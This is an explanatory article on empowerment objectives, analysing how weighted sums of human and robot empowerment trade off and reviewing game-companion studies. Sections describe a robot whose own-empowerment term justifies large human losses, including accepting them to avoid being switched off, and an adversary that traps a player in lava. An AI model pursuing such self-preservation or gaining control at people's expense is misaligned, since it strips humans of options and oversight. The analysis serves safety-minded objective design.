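# Trade-off rates and scale mismatch in weighted sums of human and AI empowerment

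## What empowerment measures and what a weight on it buys

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later sense. The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication. Three researchers at the University of Hertfordshire proposed it in 2005 as a general motive for an agent without a particular task. An agent that moves toward states of higher empowerment keeps its options open and avoids dead ends. In later work, a robot or a software agent, such as a game character, can also act to raise a person's empowerment, and some proposals have it maximize a weighted sum of the person's empowerment and its own.

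The weight in the sum sets how much of the person's control the robot will give up for more control of its own. This trade-off rate follows from the definition of empowerment in a few lines of algebra, but its practical meaning depends on how the designer sets up the two measurements.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

*Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) treats acting as sending messages. In information theory, a channel carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, and noise may corrupt it on the way. In the paper's model, the signal is the agent's choice of action, the channel is the environment, and the receiver is the agent's own sensor. The more the sensor reading reveals about the agent's action, the more the agent influenced that reading.

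Mutual information puts a number on "reveals". For an action A and a later sensor reading S it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H, the entropy, measures uncertainty in bits. H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading for someone who does not know the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty left over for someone who does. The difference is the part of the variation in the reading that comes from the agent's choice.

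Mutual information depends on how often the agent picks each action. An agent that always does the same thing transmits nothing, however much it could do. Empowerment removes this dependence by taking the largest value that any pattern of choice could achieve:

E = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions p(a) on the actions

This maximum is the channel capacity. Over a longer horizon T, A is the sequence of T actions and S is the final reading.

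Because of the maximization, empowerment describes what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of an agent at the edge of a cliff. The agent may value standing there because jumping is one more option, yet never jump because it would have so few options after the fall. An empowerment-maximizing agent estimates the empowerment of each state it could reach next and moves toward the state with the highest value.

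If a light switch always works, a person who can set it and see the lamp has one bit of empowerment over the lamp. A disconnected switch gives zero bits, and so does a lamp that flickers at random whatever the person does. If the lamp ends up in the chosen state nine times out of ten, empowerment falls by nearly half, to about 0.53 bits, because the person can never be sure that a given setting will work.

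Without noise the formula becomes a count. Each action then has exactly one outcome, so H(S | A) is zero and only H(S) remains. Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, and so, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, derive,

E = log₂ (number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach)

Their survey illustrates this with a maze of 10 by 10 cells in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put, and senses only its position. Over five steps, its empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most confined cells, where it can reach 11 cells, to 5.52 bits in the best-connected ones, where it can reach 46. The agent has 3,125 possible five-step action sequences everywhere in the maze, but sequences that end in the same cell count as one.

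Each additional bit therefore doubles the number of options. Shannon made the same point with electrical relays in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). Adding one relay to a group doubles the number of states the group can take, which adds one to the base-2 logarithm of that number.

Outcomes count as distinguishable only if the agent's own sensor can tell them apart. Klyubin and his co-authors give the example of a neurosurgeon who can see that a patient is able to make a certain neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result of the firing, this control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

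Researchers also differ over which later readings to include. The 2005 definition uses the reading at the end of the action sequence and assumes the agent fixes the whole sequence in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) lets the agent react to what it observes along the way and uses the whole trajectory of states. Without noise, this version is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. It is never smaller than the version that uses only the end state, and it can be much larger.

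### Human, robot and transfer empowerment

With two agents in the same world there are several channels to measure. Salge and Polani define three.

Robot empowerment, E_R, is the channel capacity from the robot's actions to its sensors. It is proposed as a stand-in for self-preservation, since a broken robot can't influence anything and so has zero empowerment. Human empowerment, E_H, is the channel capacity from the human's actions to the human's sensors, but the robot still acts to raise it. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's path but cannot harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, so a robot maximizing E_H would move there.

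Transfer empowerment is the capacity from one agent's actions to another's sensors. Salge and Polani prefer the human-to-robot direction, which rewards the robot for staying where the person can affect it and for responding consistently to the person. They warn that a robot that seeks only its own empowerment is likely to drift away from people over time.

Human empowerment depends on the robot's policy (its rule for choosing actions) because the robot is part of the environment through which the human acts. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make this explicit by averaging over the robot's actions when they compute the human's channel. A robot that moves erratically adds noise to that channel and lowers E_H even if it never blocks the person's path. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) models every other agent's actions as interference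 of this kind.

The three quantities can overlap. Salge and Polani note that human empowerment and human-to-robot transfer empowerment would be equal if the human and the robot both sensed the entire environment. An objective with both terms would then count the human's control twice, giving the robot's own empowerment less relative weight than the written weights suggest. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) gave the characters in their game separate sensors to avoid this overlap.

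### The exchange rate

Salge and Polani considered having the robot maximize human empowerment first and use the other terms only to break ties. They rejected this because some action nearly always gives slightly more human empowerment than the rest, so the other terms would almost never have any effect. They also doubted that people want such strict priority, since the robot would let every peaceful robot on Earth be destroyed rather than scratch one person. The obvious alternative is a weighted sum, but they ask whether any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

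Published versions have three terms. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, a 2016 paper, drove a computer-controlled game companion with a weighted sum of the player's empowerment, the companion's own and the transfer from companion to player. The 2018 paper made the player's weight negative and so turned the companion into an adversary. For the trade between human and robot control two terms are enough:

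E_H + w E_R

When w = 0, the robot maximizes only the human's empowerment, a policy Shah and colleagues call altruistic. As w grows without limit, the robot's preferences approach those of their egoistic agent, which maximizes only its own empowerment.

Suppose that a robot compares two policies, and that switching from one to the other would cost the human L bits and gain the robot G bits. The switch changes the sum by wG − L, so the robot makes it whenever

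wG > L

One additional bit of robot empowerment offsets a loss of up to w bits of human empowerment, so the exchange rate equals the weight w. If the human loses one bit, the weighted sum rises only if the robot gains more than 1/w bits.

The situation determines the conversion rate G/L, which is the number of robot bits gained for each human bit lost, while the designer chooses w. The robot takes the trade when G/L is above 1/w.

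Logarithms hide how large these quantities are. In a world without noise, let N_H be the number of outcomes open to the human and N_R the number open to the robot. Then

E_H + w E_R = log₂ N_H + w log₂ N_R = log₂ (N_H × N_R^w)

Because the logarithm is an increasing function, ranking policies by the weighted sum gives the same order as ranking them by the product N_H × N_R^w. With noise, this still holds if N_H and N_R are replaced by effective numbers of options, each equal to 2 raised to the power of the corresponding empowerment.

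At w = 0.1, halving the human's options costs one bit. To make up for it the robot needs 10 more bits, which means 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many options as before. Other weights give these break-even points:

| Weight w | Robot bits that offset one human bit | Factor by which the robot's options must grow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

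The factors in the last column may be prohibitive for a robot that pushes boxes around a room. But 10 bits is a small gain for a system that can copy files, send messages and write programs. It only needs ten independent yes-or-no settings that it can newly control and observe.

In the weighted sum, a cut from 1,024 options to 512 lowers the human's empowerment by one bit, and so does a cut from two options to one, although the second leaves the person with no choice. The robot gain needed to offset each lost bit also stays the same as the human's control runs out. A person with 32 options has five bits to lose, and at w = 0.1 a gain of more than 50 robot bits outweighs the loss of all five.

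The rate is constant in bits, but in options it depends on how many the human and the robot each have. If the human has 1,000 options and the robot has 10, again at w = 0.1, one more option for the robot justifies a loss of about nine for the human. If the robot also has 1,000, one more justifies a loss of only about a tenth of an option. So when the robot has few options, a small absolute gain for it can offset a noticeable loss for the human.

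### A bound on the human's loss

The form of the sum also limits how much the human can lose. Let π* be the policy that maximizes E_H + w E_R, and let π_H be the policy that is best for the human, the one that maximizes E_H alone. Since π* has the highest sum of all available policies,

E_H(π*) + w E_R(π*) ≥ E_H(π_H) + w E_R(π_H)

and moving terms across gives

E_H(π_H) − E_H(π*) ≤ w × [E_R(π*) − E_R(π_H)]

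The left side is what the human loses because the objective includes a term for the robot. This loss is at most w times what the robot gains. The two lines use no property of empowerment, so the same bound holds for any weighted sum of two quantities. It also holds if another available policy replaces π_H. For example, if the robot could have stood idle, the human's loss relative to idling is at most w times the robot's gain relative to idling.

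The robot's gain cannot exceed its range, the difference between the highest and lowest values of E_R across its available policies. If the range is 5 bits and w is 0.1, the human loses at most half a bit and keeps at least about 71 percent of the options that the best policy would have given. If the range is 100 bits, the same weight allows a loss of up to 10 bits, which would leave about one option in a thousand. A small weight therefore protects the human only if the robot's range is also small. To cap the human's loss at some number of bits, a designer has to know the range and keep w below that number divided by the range.

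The bound is a worst case. A robot with an enormous range may gain empowerment without reducing the human's. Once w times the range exceeds all the empowerment the human could have had, the bound no longer rules anything out.

The bound also assumes that the robot finds the true maximum and measures both terms correctly. If the robot's policy falls short of the maximum sum, the human's possible loss grows by the same amount. The effect of an error in the robot's model of what the human can do or perceive is harder to limit, because the bound then applies only to the human empowerment that the robot computes.

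### What changes the rate and what does not

Adding a constant to either term does not change which policy the robot chooses, because the constant cancels whenever two policies are compared. For example, giving the robot an indicator lamp that it can always switch and always see raises E_R by one bit in every state but leaves the robot's choices the same. A robot with high empowerment therefore poses no more danger to the human term than one with low empowerment, if their empowerment differs between policies by the same amounts.

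A change of units is also harmless if it applies to both terms. Shannon points out that changing the base of the logarithm only multiplies the measure by a constant. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, and Shah and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give units called nats instead of bits. One bit is about 0.69 nats, so converting both terms from bits to nats multiplies the whole sum by 0.69 and doesn't change the ranking of policies. But if a programmer takes the two terms from code that uses different units, the effective weight changes. With the human term in bits and the robot term in nats, a nominal weight of 0.1 on the robot term acts like 0.069. With the units the other way round, it acts like 0.144.

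Horizon, sensors and action set matter more, because they change the differences between policies, and not all by the same factor. For example, a robot on the same kind of grid as the maze, with four moves and the option of staying put, might be able to leave a long corridor one cell wide for a large open floor. The table gives the gain in E_R from that move, measured in four ways, and the human loss that each gain would justify at w = 0.1.

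| How the designer measures E_R | Outcomes in the corridor | Outcomes on the open floor | Robot's gain (bits) | Human loss it justifies (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step, final position | 3 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 5 steps, final position | 11 | 61 | 2.47 | 0.25 |
| 5 steps, final position, diagonal moves added | 11 | 121 | 3.46 | 0.35 |
| 5 steps, whole path | 243 | 3,125 | 3.68 | 0.37 |

The building and the weight are the same in every row. The robot gains a new physical ability only in the third row, but the human loss that the move can justify varies by a factor of five. The second and fourth rows differ only in what the robot's sensor records. Salge and colleagues describe a similar effect in a grid world with a box that the agent can push. An agent that can sense the box has more empowerment near it than one that cannot, although both can bring about the same states of the world.

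Changes to the human term have the opposite effect. If the designer computes E_H over a longer horizon or with a richer model of what the person perceives, a given restriction on the person will usually reduce E_H by more bits, so the same w protects the person better. If the two horizons grow together, the result depends on which term grows faster, which depends on how many actions each agent has.

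The accounting period can also change the effective weight. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state capacity in bits per window of T steps, not per step. If a designer used the per-window figure for the robot and a per-step average for the human, the effective weight on the robot's term would be T times the weight written in the formula. With a 50-step window, a written weight of 0.02 would have the effect of a weight of 1.

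## Weights chosen by experiment in a game companion

The best evidence that a weighted sum can work comes from a small video game. Guckelsberger and colleagues used a method they call coupled empowerment maximization for their 2016 game companion, and found a set of weights by trial and error. With those weights, the companion protected the player, followed the player between rooms and mostly kept out of the way, although they had not programmed any of these behaviors.

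Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues had introduced the method shortly before in *Supportive and Antagonistic Behaviour in Distributed Computational Creativity via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, a paper on creative software. It gives a general formula for any number of agents and a simple form for two, which multiplies the other agent's empowerment by α and the acting agent's own by 1 − α. The exchange rate w is then (1 − α)/α, so α = 0.5 gives a rate of 1, and a rate of 0.1 requires an α of about 0.91. The paper contains predictions but no experiment. The later game-companion study added a transfer term and tested the extended method.

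### The formula and its weights

The test game is a dungeon crawler, in which the player moves through rooms and corridors and fights enemies on the way to a goal. The player, the companion and the enemies take turns in that order. Each can move one step, shoot in the direction it faces, or idle. On its turn the companion chooses the action a that maximizes

α_P E[E_P | a] + α_T E[E_T | a] + α_C E[E_C | a]

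E_P is the player's empowerment, E_C is the companion's, and E_T is the transfer empowerment from the companion's actions to the player's sensor. E[… | a] is the average over the possible outcomes of action a.

To compute this, the companion first predicts how the enemies will respond to each of its possible actions, and calculates the player's empowerment in the resulting states. It then considers every action the player could take next, treating them as equally likely, and calculates its own empowerment and the transfer empowerment in the states that follow. Each of the three values is calculated over the next two actions. There are six possible actions (four moves, shooting and idling), which gives 36 sequences of two actions but about 60 million sequences of ten. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes this growth in computation as a drawback of the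 whole approach.

The weights are 0.5 for the player's empowerment, 0.3 for transfer and 0.2 for the companion's own empowerment. Their order matches three duties that the researchers set for a companion: keep the player alive, support the player, and stay alive to keep helping. The researchers chose the exact values by experiment and used the same ones in every scenario.

Dividing all three weights by 0.5 leaves the companion's choices unchanged and gives

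E_P + 0.6 E_T + 0.4 E_C

The exchange rate between the player's empowerment and the companion's own is therefore 0.4, so the companion must gain more than 2.5 bits to justify taking one from the player. But the transfer term also measures the companion's control over what the player perceives. An action that raises both E_T and E_C by one bit offsets the loss of one bit by the player. Salge and Polani later gave this as one reason to prefer transfer in the human-to-robot direction, since rewarding the robot for its influence on the human encourages it to take control away from the human when the two compete to control the same thing.

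### Protecting the player

In the first scenario, an enemy is about to shoot the player, and the companion can shoot the enemy. A dead player has zero empowerment, so the player's term is highest when the companion faces the enemy at close range or steps into the line of fire. The companion kills the enemy whenever α_P is above zero, regardless of the values of α_C and α_T.

The scenario contains hardly any trade-off, so this is weak evidence that a tiny weight on the human is generally enough. The enemy is aiming at the player, and the companion loses little or nothing by shooting it. When the companion has nothing to lose, any positive weight on the human term determines what it does.

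The rescue initially worked only if the lookahead was larger than the player's remaining health. In many games a wounded character moves and shoots as well as a healthy one until its health reaches zero. A companion that looks two actions ahead therefore sees no loss of empowerment when a player with plenty of health takes a hit. The researchers corrected this by making injuries reduce a character's abilities in the companion's model. An action has its normal effect with probability

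γ = current health / maximum health

and otherwise leads to the state that idling would have produced.

In a simplified case, a character can step in four directions or idle, and senses only its position one step later. With the correction, its empowerment is 2.32 bits at full health, 1.53 bits at three quarters, 1 bit at half and 0.5 bits at one quarter. Without it, empowerment would be 2.32 bits at every health level above zero. Because an injury now counts as a loss of bits, the companion also protects the player from non-fatal injuries, although the weights are the same as before.

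### Following the player without getting in the way

The second scenario has two rooms joined by a narrow corridor. The player walks from one to the other, and the companion should follow. The companion's own empowerment is lower in the corridor, because it can't move north or south there and many of its action sequences end in the same place. If it maximized only its own empowerment, it would go to the middle of the room and stay there. Transfer empowerment favors following the player, since it is high only where the companion can influence what the player senses.

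With the other weights at their defaults, the companion follows the player if α_T is at least 0.3. This is also the default, so the chosen weights have no reported margin in this scenario. The threshold depends on the map, as a rough count shows. If the companion senses only its position, two steps can take it to 13 cells on an open floor (3.70 bits) but only 5 in a long corridor (2.32 bits). Entering the corridor then lowers its own empowerment by 1.38 bits, or 0.28 after multiplying by its weight of 0.2. If the player's empowerment is the same either way, the companion enters only if its transfer empowerment rises by more than 0.92 bits. A different room, sensor or lookahead would change these figures and could move the threshold above 0.3.

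The third scenario tests whether the companion blocks the player. A companion in an adjacent cell takes away one of the player's moves, which lowers E_P, and the player restricts the companion in the same way. On their own, these two terms would push the characters apart. With the transfer term added, the companion stays close but prefers the cells diagonal to the player, from which it can walk ahead or behind.

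This scenario also exposed a problem with the companion's own empowerment term. The companion treated all of the player's actions as equally likely, including shooting it, so it might flee from the player's line of fire. The researchers added what they call a trust function, which changes how the companion averages over the player's next moves. The average now leaves out any move that is more likely than a threshold τ to reduce the companion's empowerment from a positive value to zero. It still includes moves that are unlikely to kill the companion.

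The researchers describe the health correction as a shortcut that a longer lookahead would make unnecessary. But they consider some coordination like the other correction, in which the companion assumes that the player will not kill it, strictly necessary for supportive behavior. So the weights alone did not produce a good companion. The term for the companion's own empowerment gave it a reason to avoid the player it was supposed to help, and the assumption removed that reason.

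### When both are in danger

In the last scenario, one enemy threatens the companion while another threatens the player, so the companion must choose. If the player has enough health to survive a hit, the companion first escapes its own attacker and lets the player be hurt. It then kills the player's attacker before the player dies, and then the remaining enemy. If the player has only one health point left, the companion saves the player and dies.

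The best argument for weights over a strict order of priority is that they let the companion accept a small loss of the player's empowerment to avoid losing all of its own, and still give up its life when the player's is at stake.

The weight at which the companion sacrifices itself is slightly ambiguous. Guckelsberger and colleagues write that it does so "for the default parameter configuration" and α_P > 0.5, but the default α_P is 0.5. They also say that the defaults work in all scenarios, so they probably mean 0.5 and above. They report no lower value at which the companion still sacrifices itself, so the default is at the edge of the range known to work, as it is in the corridor.

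The health correction may make the choice closer than it looks. In the simplified case above, suppose that maximum health is two points, the companion is unhurt, and transfer empowerment is zero once either character is dead. A player with one point left has 1 bit, which contributes 0.5 to the sum. The companion has 2.32 bits, which contribute 0.46, so it sacrifices itself by a margin of 0.04. If maximum health were four points, a player with one point left would have 0.5 bits, which contribute 0.25, and the companion would let the player die. These figures are not the study's, but they illustrate a general problem. When a person has already lost most of their empowerment, saving them adds less to the sum.

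### What happens when the weights change

In their 2018 paper on adversaries, Guckelsberger and colleagues used the same method with a negative weight on the player's empowerment. The default weights were 0.5 for the adversary's own empowerment, −0.5 for the player's and 0.1 for transfer, with a lookahead of three. Given a ranged weapon, this adversary stayed in its own part of the map and shot the player only when the player entered it. They then changed the weight on the player's empowerment to −1 and cut the weight on the adversary's own to 0.1 or less. This version, which they call a daredevil, chased the player and took more risks.

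In another test, the adversary could push the player into lava and heal them. At the default weights, it pushed the player in, then healed them enough to keep them alive but not enough to let them escape, because a living player it could still control added to its own empowerment. With a lower weight on its own empowerment, it let the player die.

The researchers present this sensitivity as an advantage, since a game designer can create different characters by adjusting a few numbers. In a system meant to protect people, it is a reason for caution, because a moderate change in the weights can produce a different kind of behavior.

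### Quantitative evidence

Both game studies are qualitative: the researchers built scenarios, watched what the character did and described it. The companion study has no human participants, no scores and no comparison with another type of companion. Guckelsberger's 2020 doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Motivation in Computational Creativity Applied to Videogames*, still described the work as two qualitative, observational studies.

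*A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents* is a master's thesis from Aalto University in Finland, advised by Guckelsberger. It reports a larger test of the method, with 39,240 runs of a game on 120 maps with varying rules. The player was a program using Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by simulating many possible continuations. The program played alongside characters with three different settings of the empowerment method.

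The setting meant to be hostile worked, since the player scored fewer points than with a character that acted at random. The setting meant to be supportive did not produce supportive behavior, although the settings did change how often the player and the character chose each action.

This result weakens the case for tuned weights, but it doesn't show that the weights were the problem. The player was a program that planned its own moves and may not have needed much help, and the rules differed from those of the original game. Still, the only large test showed no sign of the helpful behavior seen in four hand-built scenarios.

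Later research offers little evidence about the weights, partly because work on AI assistants has tended to maximize the human's empowerment alone. For example, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program so that the human can concentrate on design decisions. Such an objective has no term for the robot's empowerment, so there is no weight to tune. Most of this work also involves only one assistant and one simulated user, as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out. The game companion likewise served only one player.

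### Why these weights were workable

The player and the companion are almost the same kind of agent. Both can move, shoot and idle, and both sense their own position, direction and health, and other characters within two cells. Their sensors differ only in that the player also perceives whether the game is running, won or lost. The companion computes both empowerments over two actions, and the health correction applies to both characters in the same way.

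As a result, each of the three empowerments is at most log₂ 36, or 5.17 bits, because an agent can't transmit more information than its choice among 36 action sequences contains. After weighting, the player's term can contribute up to 2.58 bits, transfer up to 1.55 and the companion's own term up to 1.03. The weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 therefore give a fair idea of how much each term can matter, though they would not if the companion had thousands of actions or a much longer lookahead than the player.

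Even with equal ceilings, the weights don't guarantee that the player keeps any control. Extending the bound on the human's loss to three terms shows that the player can lose up to 0.4 times the range of E_C plus 0.6 times the range of E_T. If both ranges reach the ceiling, that is 5.17 bits, all the empowerment the player could have. The companion behaved well because it rarely had a chance in the game to make large gains at the player's expense.

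The 2018 paper did include a test with unequal abilities. The adversary could fly and shoot from a distance, while the player could only walk and fight at close range. The adversary escaped over the lava whenever the player attacked, and returned to shoot once the player moved away. But the weight on the player was negative, so the sum rose both when the adversary gained power and when the player lost it. The test therefore doesn't show whether a positive weight would restrain a character that is much more capable than the player.

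Guckelsberger and colleagues caution that the companion's exact configuration of weights might not work in an arbitrary game. Salge makes a broader claim in *Games that auto-create content, including non-player character behaviour*, a 2020 summary from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service. He says that the companion would adapt to new rules and still behave sensibly. Empowerment can be recomputed for any rules, but new rules also change how many bits each action gains or loses, while the weights stay the same.

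The companion study suggests two alternatives. One is a priority order, in which the companion maximizes the player's empowerment first, then transfer, then its own. Salge and Polani rejected strict priority a year later. The other is to evolve the weights by having a general game-playing program play many games with the companion. This would replace the researchers' judgment with a search, which requires a measure of success, such as the player's score, and many games in which bad weights do no lasting harm. For designers who need predictable behavior, the researchers also suggest forbidding certain actions, even when those actions score highest on the weighted sum.

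## Why more actions and a longer horizon can outweigh a small weight

The companion game compared two characters with the same six actions and the same two-step lookahead. A person and an AI system rarely match so closely. The system may have thousands of actions where the person has dozens, and its designer may compute its empowerment over a longer horizon. Both differences raise the highest value that robot empowerment could take in any situation, so they can increase the loss of human empowerment that the same weight justifies.

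### Where the ceilings come from

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(A; S) also equals H(A) − H(A | S). Since entropy is never negative, I(A; S) can't exceed either H(A) or H(S).

An agent that chooses among n actions at each of T steps has nᵀ possible action sequences. The entropy of its choice is at most the logarithm of that number, so

E ≤ T log₂ n

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state the same ceiling for their whole-path version of empowerment.

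Doubling the number of actions adds one bit per step to the ceiling, while doubling the horizon doubles the ceiling. For the game companion, twelve actions instead of six would raise the ceiling from 5.17 bits to 7.17, and four steps instead of two would raise it to 10.34. The designer sets the horizon, and may want a longer one for an AI system that plans further ahead, but it is not the length of task that the system can complete.

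The sensor sets the other ceiling. If it can show m different readings, the final reading carries at most log₂ m bits, however many steps come before it:

E (final reading) ≤ the smaller of T log₂ n and log₂ m

A whole path of T readings can take up to mᵀ forms, so its sensor ceiling is T log₂ m, which keeps growing with the horizon.

Actual empowerment can be far below these ceilings. In the 10 by 10 maze, five actions over five steps give a ceiling of 11.61 bits, but the agent's empowerment never exceeds 5.52 bits. Salge and colleagues point out that over 100 steps the agent could reach every cell from every other, so its empowerment would be log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, everywhere. They note that empowerment is also the same everywhere for an agent that senses every action it has taken, because its action sequences are always distinguishable. They use the name "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" for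 this problem, in which an agent that knows everything and can do everything has no reason to prefer one state to another.

A high ceiling alone therefore doesn't threaten the human term, because only differences between policies count. But if some policies leave the robot broken or switched off, with zero empowerment, the range is the full height of the plateau. In the maze, staying on adds at most 2.32 bits over one step. Over 100 steps, it adds at most 6.64 bits if only the final position counts and 232 bits if the whole path counts. At w = 0.1, staying on would justify human losses of up to 0.23, 0.66 and 23.2 bits. So with a long horizon, the robot can be indifferent to where it stands and still accept a much larger human loss to avoid being switched off.

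### Final reading or whole path

Suppose a door is about to lock, and the robot must choose whether to spend the horizon in a corridor one cell wide or on an open floor. Both extend further than the robot can travel. As before, it can step in four directions or stay put. After T steps it could be in any of 2T + 1 cells in the corridor or 2T² + 2T + 1 cells on the floor. It could take 3ᵀ different paths in the corridor or 5ᵀ on the floor. The table gives the bits the robot gains by choosing the floor and the human loss that this gain justifies at w = 0.1.

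| Horizon (steps) | Gain, final position (bits) | Human loss it justifies | Gain, whole path (bits) | Human loss it justifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.47 | 0.25 | 3.68 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 3.40 | 0.34 | 7.37 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 5.66 | 0.57 | 36.85 | 3.68 |
| 100 | 6.65 | 0.67 | 73.70 | 7.37 |

When empowerment is measured by the final position only, making the horizon 20 times as long less than triples the gain. The gain grows in proportion to the horizon if the whole path counts, and at 100 steps it is enough to offset a human loss of 7.37 bits. A loss that large would leave the person with about one of every 165 options they had.

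In real rooms, walls limit the final-position figures further. If the corridor has 20 cells and the floor has 2,000, the final-position gain levels off at log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, once the horizon is long enough to cross either space. The whole-path gain has no such limit, because the robot can keep making distinguishable choices after it has visited every cell.

How much a longer robot horizon can hurt the human therefore depends on how empowerment is defined. If it is measured over the final reading, the robot's range can't exceed log₂ m, so the loss bound allows the human to lose at most w log₂ m bits at any horizon. If it is measured over the whole path, the allowed loss grows without limit as the horizon does.

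Measuring just the final sensor reading protects the human only if that reading has few possible values. A position on a map does, but a software agent may be able to read back a file it has written. One kilobyte of storage has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, so its ceiling is 8,000 bits, and at w = 0.01 the human could lose up to 80 bits. Memory also weakens the distinction between the two definitions. If the robot's sensor includes a log of its actions, the final reading contains the whole history, and its capacity grows with the horizon until the log is full.

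### The companion with a longer lookahead

Suppose the designer gives the game companion a lookahead of ten steps and leaves the player's at two. The companion's maximum empowerment rises to 25.85 bits, so its term can contribute up to 0.2 × 25.85 = 5.17 bits, twice the player's maximum of 2.58. The two terms have equal maximums when the companion looks five steps ahead.

Transfer empowerment also starts from the companion's actions, so the designer might lengthen its horizon too, and its term could then contribute up to 7.75 bits. Together, the two terms that depend on the companion's actions could contribute up to 12.92 bits, five times the player's maximum, even though the player's term still has the largest written weight.

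These are upper limits, and the companion of Guckelsberger and colleagues uses only the final sensor reading, so a count for a large empty floor gives a better idea of what it would do. Suppose that each character senses its position and the direction it faces, which is the direction of its last move. With no one nearby, shooting has the same visible result as idling. After two steps, a character can have 20 different final readings, because its last move could have gone in any of four directions from any of five cells. After ten steps, it can have 724. If the sensor records the whole path, each step has five distinguishable outcomes.

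| How the designer measures empowerment | Player, 2 steps (bits) | Companion, 10 steps (bits) | Player's term × 0.5 | Companion's term × 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling from the number of actions | 5.17 | 25.85 | 2.58 | 5.17 |
| Whole path, empty floor | 4.64 | 23.22 | 2.32 | 4.64 |
| Final reading, empty floor | 4.32 | 9.50 | 2.16 | 1.90 |

If either the companion or the player must die, both are unhurt, and transfer doesn't affect the choice, the companion compares the figures in the last two columns. It saves itself if the figures are based on the whole path, but still saves the player if they are based on the final reading, even though the companion's lookahead is five times as long.

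Using the final reading would produce the same failure on a large enough floor, where the companion's term overtakes the player's at 16 steps. It never does on a map of 400 cells, because four directions in 400 cells make 1,600 possible readings, which is at most 10.64 bits, or 2.13 after weighting. A larger map could therefore change whom the companion saves, even with the same weights and lookahead.

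### A robot with a thousand switches

The number of actions can matter as much as the horizon when a robot controls many things at once. Suppose a robot could take over 1,000 independent switches, set each one on or off in a single step, and sense all of their positions. Its action set would then contain 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, and its empowerment over the switches would be 1,000 bits.

At w = 0.01, a gain of 1,000 bits justifies any human loss below 10 bits, which could leave someone who had 1,024 options with little more than one. A single switch justifies a loss of only 0.01 bits, or about 0.7 percent of the person's options. But a thousand such reductions, each applied to the options left by the previous ones, cut the total by a factor of about a thousand.

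A slower robot can reach the same figure over a longer horizon. If it can flip at most one switch per step, it has 1,001 actions and 9.97 bits of empowerment over one step. Over ten steps it can produce any pattern that differs from the starting one in at most ten switches, which gives 77.8 bits. After 1,000 steps it can reach every pattern, so final-reading empowerment levels off at 1,000 bits. Whole-path empowerment is 9,967 bits by then and keeps rising by about 10 bits per step.

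The next table applies the loss bound to several robots and gives the weight that keeps the human's loss below one bit. It assumes that the range equals the ceiling, which would happen if one available policy gave the robot its maximum empowerment and another gave it none.

| Robot | Range (bits) | Weight must be below | Loss allowed at w = 0.01 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game companion, 2 steps | 5.17 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
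| Game companion, 10 steps | 25.85 | 0.039 | 0.26 |
| 100 switches | 100 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 switches | 1,000 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 1 kilobyte of storage | 8,000 | 0.000125 | 80 |
| 1,000 switches, set again at each of 10 steps, whole path | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| 1 megabyte of storage | 8,000,000 | 0.000000125 | 80,000 |

In the lower rows, the allowed loss may exceed everything the person had, so a weight of 0.01 offers no guarantee.

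A designer could choose a weight small enough for the last row, but the robot term would then have almost no effect in ordinary situations. At that weight, a choice that changed the robot's empowerment by 5 bits would change the sum by less than a millionth of a bit. The right weight can also become outdated, because an update that gives a software agent access to a new database or set of tools may increase its range a thousandfold without changing the weight.

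### Strength and independent channels in continuous control

A motor's torque or a car's steering angle can take infinitely many values, so the number of actions no longer puts a finite limit on empowerment. Without noise, a single continuous control could transmit unlimited information. Researchers avoid this by assuming that the sensor adds random noise and that the agent's actions have limited power (average squared size).

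Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, treat the agent's observations as a matrix multiplied by its action sequence, plus noise from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Standard linear algebra splits such a system into independent channels. The capacity in bits is then

E = ½ Σ log₂(1 + gᵢ pᵢ), with the powers pᵢ adding up to at most P

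Here gᵢ describes how strongly channel i carries a signal compared with the noise, and pᵢ is the power that the agent puts into it. The best division of power follows a rule known as water-filling:

pᵢ = μ − 1/gᵢ if this is positive, and zero otherwise

The constant μ makes the powers add up to P. Good channels receive more power, and channels that are too noisy receive none.

The strength of channels and the number of channels have very different effects in the formula. In the next table, the robot starts with one channel that has g = 1 and a power of 15, which gives 2 bits. The designer then multiplies either the power or the number of identical channels.

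| Multiplied by | One channel with more power (bits) | More channels sharing a power of 15 (bits) | More channels with a power of 15 each (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3.62 | 6.61 | 20 |
| 100 | 5.28 | 10.08 | 200 |

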